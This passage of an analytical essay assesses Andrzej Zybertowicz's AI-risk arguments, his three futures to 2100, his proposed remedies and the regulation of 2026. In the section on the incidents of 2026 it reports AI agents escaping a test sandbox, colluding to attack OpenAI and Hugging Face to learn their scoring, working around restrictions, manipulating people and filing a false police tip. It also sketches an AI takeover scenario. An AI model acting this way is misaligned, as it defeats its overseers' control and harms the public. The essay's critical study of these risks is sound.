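All five premises are familiar from English-language writing about AI risk, whose best-known authors include Bostrom, Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Zybertowicz shows little sign of working from their books. He mentions none of them in his essay, and it is unclear whether he cites any of the six in *AI Eksploracja*. The essay does borrow the phrase "the coming wave" from Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. In Skierniewice he cited Hassabis, and in the lecture he cited a prediction by Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, that the digital revolution would lead people to treat the individual as a set of numbers.

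The resemblances go beyond the definition of superintelligence. The oxygen example recalls one in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), where an AI makes the oceans less acidic by a process that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Zybertowicz could easily have met such ideas in Polish, since Bostrom's book is available in translation and Kozera (2021) discussed it in an article that covers both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The latter holds that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and stopping people from changing its goals.

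Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, relies on reasoning of this kind. He observes that nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligence's goals would match humanity's long-term good, or even knows whether that problem can be solved. He therefore thinks that humans would very probably lose control of a superintelligence, and that this could well kill them all. His version explains what the oxygen example does not, which is why an AI with a harmless task might seek power and resist correction. But it depends on a machine with firm goals of its own and superhuman abilities. Zybertowicz says less about how AI would take over, but much of what he fears could come from weaker systems in the hands of reckless companies.

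### The incidents of 2026

In 2024, Zybertowicz and Michalewski had to rely largely on analogies for their argument. More direct evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around the restrictions of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. They reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the testers would score them.

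Rzeczpospolita reported in August that agents from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to systems during tests, and that an Anthropic model had tried to manipulate people. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

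These incidents best support the premise about goals. The OpenAI agents apparently had the goal of scoring well and pursued it past limits their makers had expected to hold, much as in the oxygen example but with far less power. The incidents also show why copying matters, since hundreds of agents took part together. Michalewski's claim that humanity always adds safeguards looks weaker, although OpenAI had reduced protections for the test and monitoring eventually caught the agents.

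In a September 2026 interview with naTemat.pl, *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, says that the agents went beyond what the testers expected but did not take control, and that people could ultimately shut them down, if not always immediately. The delay can be long, because people first have to notice that something is wrong. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

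Marciniak also notices that dire warnings about AI usually appear just as a company announces a new model. He doesn't deny that the models can be dangerous, but he wonders whether the timing is coincidence or clever marketing. His suspicion is reasonable, though the leading companies now release models so often that almost any warning will fall close to a launch. Some of the people giving warnings also have no model to promote. In September, Benchmark.pl's *Był w środku wyścigu AI. Teraz ostrzega przed katastrofą* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left Anthropic and was warning about the race between the laboratories. The July break-in was also bad publicity for OpenAI, since California sued the company over it, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building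 AI without safeguards*.

In his lecture, Zybertowicz said that only an AI catastrophe, neither too strong nor too weak, would show humanity that it should slow down. Michalewski found this naive, since wars of that size have occurred in virtually every century and people have learned nothing from them. The incidents of 2026 were far milder than a catastrophe, and the companies did learn something from them. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though neither it nor OpenAI left the AI race.

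## The three futures he describes and the remedies he proposes

Zybertowicz gives his fullest forecast in his essay on the 21st century for issue 500 of the weekly *Teologia Polityczna Co Tydzień*. The essay is undated but almost certainly appeared around New Year 2026. It looks back on the first quarter of the century, and the editors celebrated the issue together with the weekly's tenth birthday on 12 January, according to Teologia Polityczna's *Urodziny „Teologii Politycznej Co Tydzień”*.

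Zybertowicz describes three futures and follows each from 2025 to 2100. He gives a probability of about 3% to a hard and painful path to human wellbeing and about 60% to digital authoritarianism combined with regional collapses. The third future is the elimination or far-reaching dehumanization of humanity. He thinks nobody can rationally estimate its probability, though it seems to him much higher than 3%. He calls his probabilities and dates subjective.

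### A painful path to wellbeing

Even in the good future, wars, epidemics, financial crashes and mass cyberattacks by AI claim millions of victims between 2025 and 2040 and finally discredit techno-enthusiasm. Antitrust cases in the European Union and the United States end the monopoly of the big technology companies. Brain implants cause health scandals that turn people against transhumanism, the programme of changing or enhancing human beings with technology. Rival states see how close they have come to catastrophe and sign agreements, such as a United Nations treaty on AI ethics in 2035.

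The next twenty years are also painful. Regulators ban personalized echo chambers, the companies' profits fall and a recession follows. Automation causes mass unemployment, so governments introduce a basic income, which deepens inequality between regions. China and the United States divide the world into spheres of influence but cooperate to diagnose common dangers. After 2060, people regain a balanced wellbeing, and a corrected AI helps them make long-term forecasts.

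### Digital authoritarianism

The future he considers most likely could come about without a sharp break from the present. Until 2040, technology companies strengthen their position through lobbying and increasingly refined "brain rot", slang for the mental dulling caused by trivial online content. They deploy software that predicts or programs people's behaviour and call it personalization. China exports what he calls "digital Leninism", and the United States and other countries adapt it in the name of security. Asia booms while Africa falls behind, and other countries use force against the resulting migration.

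From 2040 to 2060, cyberwars black out parts of Europe, AI steers public opinion, and human relationships become permanently shallow. By the end of the century, authoritarian rule through AI is normal. An American and a Chinese bloc keep growing, and the Russian Federation has long since disappeared. Part of humanity lives in something like late-feudal poverty while the rich "evolve" in enclaves. Civilization survives, but people no longer know whether they are ruled by wicked oligarchs or by AI models that fight one another behind the scenes.

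### Elimination or dehumanization

The worst future starts in almost the same way, with companies blocking regulation and states racing each other towards the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself so fast that people cannot foresee what comes next. Implants wear away people's sense of identity, and AI simulations replace family relationships.

In a scenario Zybertowicz describes, AI begins to develop by itself between 2040 and 2060 and confines people to "mental reserves" to keep them out of its way. It wipes data from the brains of the most talented people, who still understand what is happening and try to organize. Many others upload their minds to computers and lose their bodies, which hides that AI is killing part of humanity, for instance through pandemics it directs. After 2060, it either eliminates the species or absorbs the survivors into a *Matrix*-like existence in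 which wellbeing is an illusion. The first people it absorbs are the billionaires who promoted the merger.

Nobody knows whether some of these steps are possible. No one has ever uploaded a mind, for example. But the core of the story requires only that AI develops by itself, that states lose control of it and that it treats people as an obstacle.

### What the percentages mean

If the three futures are the only possibilities, the one he says nobody can estimate has a 37% probability. That is several times the median answers of 5% and 10% that AI researchers gave in surveys, although his category also includes dehumanization. He can avoid the figure only by allowing for other futures. AI could disappoint, democracies could cope imperfectly, or a nuclear war unrelated to AI could break out. He mentions none of these and presents his three scenarios as the answer to what the century will be.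 Even without the subtraction, his ranking implies a probability between 3% and 60% for the worst future.

The percentages make sense only for the broad headings. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, so a future with a UN treaty in 2035 and an American-Chinese division of the world has far less than a 3% chance of coming true as described.

In March 2025 he had put the chance of getting through the dangerous phase of AI without catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, about a thirtieth of the 3% he gives the good future. Whether the two figures conflict depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If he meant only a permanent loss of control, they conflict, because humans may still be in charge in the future to which he gives 60%. If shocks with millions of victims also count, the good future is a catastrophe followed by a recovery, and the 1 in 1,000 would be the chance of something better than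 any of the three futures.

In the introduction to the interview, Wójcik-Brzezińska compares AI to a minefield and puts the chance of crossing it without losing a leg at 1 in 1,000. This fits the second reading, because people can survive losing a leg. But the exact wording deserves caution, since an editor claimed in a note in the same interview that Hassabis is not a Nobel laureate, when in fact he shared the 2024 chemistry prize.

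Zybertowicz explains neither number. Forecasters often give subjective probabilities for unprecedented events, but a good forecaster explains what raised or lowered the figure and what would change it. Zybertowicz says why he thinks the good future is unlikely, but not why he chose 3% rather than 10% or 0.3%. Readers can conclude from the 3% only that he has very little hope.

### Extinction, dehumanization and oppression

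Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the future of Earth-originating intelligent life, not just humanity. Human extinction would normally qualify, but the case would be less clear if a thriving machine civilization remained, because the machines could count as such life. Permanent dehumanization also qualifies, and people living inside an illusion run by AI would have little chance of reversing it.

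Lasting oppression is harder to classify. Bostrom listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks in 2002, but Zybertowicz's authoritarian world has two rival blocs and swings between boom and collapse. Such a world could change again after 2100, as the Soviet Union broke up after seeming permanent. AI surveillance might make rebellion much harder than it was then, so the regime could become an existential catastrophe, but the essay does not imply that it would. His 60% therefore describes mainly a civilizational threat. The distinction is blurred, though, because humans would already have lost control if the AI models behind the scenes were the real rulers.

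The two men also disagree about which potential is worth protecting. Bostrom is sympathetic to transhumanism and thinks a greatly changed posthuman civilization could be a very good outcome. He counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people live on in comfort. By that standard, a permanent moratorium could also be a catastrophe. Zybertowicz worries about the opposite case, in which technology advances but the beings who enjoy it have lost empathy and real relationships.

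### Are his dates too late?

Zybertowicz expects AI to start developing by itself between 2040 and 2060. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects something similar much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Such a system could take over improving AI, though it would not necessarily escape control. The group had just shortened its forecasts sharply, which is a reason not to treat any one date as firm.

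If the group is even roughly right, the good future unfolds too slowly. The UN treaty would come eight years after AI had replaced the researchers, and the great warning shock might come too late for people to act on it. By his own reasoning, he should then give the good future less than a 3% chance. His dates also fit poorly with his remarks in Skierniewice, where he reportedly said that AI was one step from slipping out of control and that there was no time left for debates.

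### Slowing technology down

Zybertowicz wanted to slow technology down well before he focused on AI. In his interview with Domarecki, he called a "technological moratorium" necessary, based on the analysis in *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* (2015). He said that people must stop idolizing innovation and should often see it as a curse, because it tears social bonds apart.

He presented the idea to Italian readers in a June 2020 interview, which *La Repubblica* headlined "Dear supporters of the Enlightenment, you have lost. Now it's our turn," proposing a moratorium on the acceleration of technology. Taken literally, this would let technology keep changing at its present speed, but Dziennik.pl summarizes him as arguing that the world has to stop. Either version would be hard to enforce, because nobody can measure the speed of technology as a whole or tell when a government has exceeded the limit.

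The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 was narrower, covering only the most powerful AI systems. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). According to The Decoder, it had no effect on the industry's pace.

In October 2025 the institute issued a new statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the step (Euronews, 2025). Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Harari signed, and the number of signatures reached 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It is unclear whether Zybertowicz signed or publicly backed this statement or the institute's earlier appeal. The new statement addresses the worst future he describes but not the authoritarian one, which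 companies and governments could build without superintelligence.

He has also proposed a remedy that a single town or school could start. In the Domarecki interview he called for deliberately cutting institutions and whole areas of life off from the network, and for making it fashionable to live offline. He had earlier called for "cyber-free social institutions" at a conference in Krakow in October 2017. Offline institutions would preserve skills and give people something to fall back on if digital systems failed, but they would not protect anyone from an AI that directed pandemics.

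### Inspectors, antitrust and techno-enthusiasts

In Skierniewice, Zybertowicz called for an institution on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency and cited Hassabis, who he said had proposed such regulators. Hassabis is useful to cite because he knows the technology and would have to submit to the inspections himself. But he also leads DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race, whose young engineers Zybertowicz had earlier called too inexperienced to see the danger.

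The comparison with nuclear power has spread in Poland. Chrabota (2026), in *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia*, argues that AI is approaching the danger once posed by the atom and needs similar limits. IAEA inspectors can account for nuclear material because it is scarce and physical. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large data centre, which is hard to hide, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Inspectors also need governments' consent. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

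Breaking up the largest companies through antitrust action would reduce their power to lobby, but it could also create more competitors and so intensify the race that Zybertowicz fears most. Competition law can also hinder a slowdown, since rivals who agree to delay a product may look like a cartel. Antitrust action would help in his good future only if governments also set rules for every company.

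His appeal to "cut off the oxygen" to techno-enthusiasts is vaguer. In the lecture Michalewski responded to, Zybertowicz called them a poorly paid army that helps corporations evade regulation, so he presumably wants people to deny them attention and prestige. Michalewski answers that one could equally call techno-pessimists a poorly paid army of corrupt politicians and interest groups. Neither insult helps anyone decide whether a particular rule is good. If Zybertowicz means that enthusiasts should be kept out of public debate, this would exclude people who might spot mistakes in the pessimists' case.

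### Suleyman's wave

Zybertowicz does not expect persuasion to bring these remedies about. In the essay, he argues that the good future requires people to break through echo chambers, disinformation, lobbying and polarization, and that rational argument cannot achieve this. He thinks only the "coming wave," in Suleyman's sense of the phrase, might do so.

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman describes a wave of technologies, above all AI and synthetic biology, that spread faster than states can contain them. Zybertowicz changes the meaning of "wave" to the resulting disasters, including wars, artificially produced mental illnesses and battles between AI models.

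The three futures resemble Suleyman's argument more closely than the borrowed phrase does. Suleyman fears that dangerous technologies will lead to catastrophe if they spread freely, and that governments will turn to oppressive surveillance to prevent this. He sees only a narrow path between the two. Zybertowicz may have taken his scheme from the book, though he does not say so. But Suleyman proposes steps that companies and governments could take now, whereas Zybertowicz waits for a disaster to make them willing to act. Suleyman's own conduct gives some support to Zybertowicz's pessimism. Now head of Microsoft's AI division, Suleyman said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be inventing it" until its safety is proven, but Euronews noted that he was not among the signatories of the 2025 statement.

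### Would a catastrophe teach anyone?

Zybertowicz thinks humanity needs a moderately strong AI catastrophe as a warning, because a weak one would change nothing and a very strong one would leave nobody able to respond. Michalewski thinks wars have taught humanity nothing, pointing out that even the Second World War, with its extermination camps, did not stop madmen in power from starting new wars whenever they want.

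Michalewski is wrong that such disasters have taught people nothing. After the Second World War, states founded the United Nations and outlawed genocide, and France and Germany have not fought each other since. Evidently, it does not always take millions of victims to prompt change, since governments adopted conventions on early warning and mutual help in nuclear emergencies five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

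A better objection comes from Zybertowicz's own account of the Covid-19 pandemic. It killed millions, and he complained that it strengthened people's faith in technological solutions. If society can no longer diagnose its problems, it may misread the next shock too. Frightened people might also demand more surveillance, as many did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and so help bring about the authoritarian future.

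Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz compare a possible AI shock to the Black Death, which is not an encouraging precedent in this respect. Many towns blamed the Jews and massacred them. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced an early form of quarantine only in 1377, almost thirty years after the plague arrived. People did learn from the disaster, but they might not have thirty years to learn from one caused by a fast-moving technology.

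### Regulation in 2026

Some regulation has arrived without a catastrophe on that scale. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois went further in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

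These laws are evidence against the idea that only mass death can move legislators, but they fall well short of the decisive regulation Zybertowicz has in mind. They mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and none of them slows the race. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

Public warnings have also become much more common. In September, Bendyk wrote in *Sztuczna apokalipsa* (2026) that reports of AI agents slipping out of their makers' control were appearing almost daily, and that the Pope, leading researchers, politicians and even heads of technology companies were calling for action. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office stated in *We need to draw a line in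 the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has thus taken up one of Zybertowicz's central concerns, although the compact is still a proposal.

The American president is an obstacle to such an international agency. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September about the warnings from technology companies, he replied that the United States was ahead of China in AI, as Chrabota recounts. Zybertowicz expects this kind of rivalry to block agreement. In November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Without American consent, the agency could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or most of the other laboratories that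 build the strongest models.
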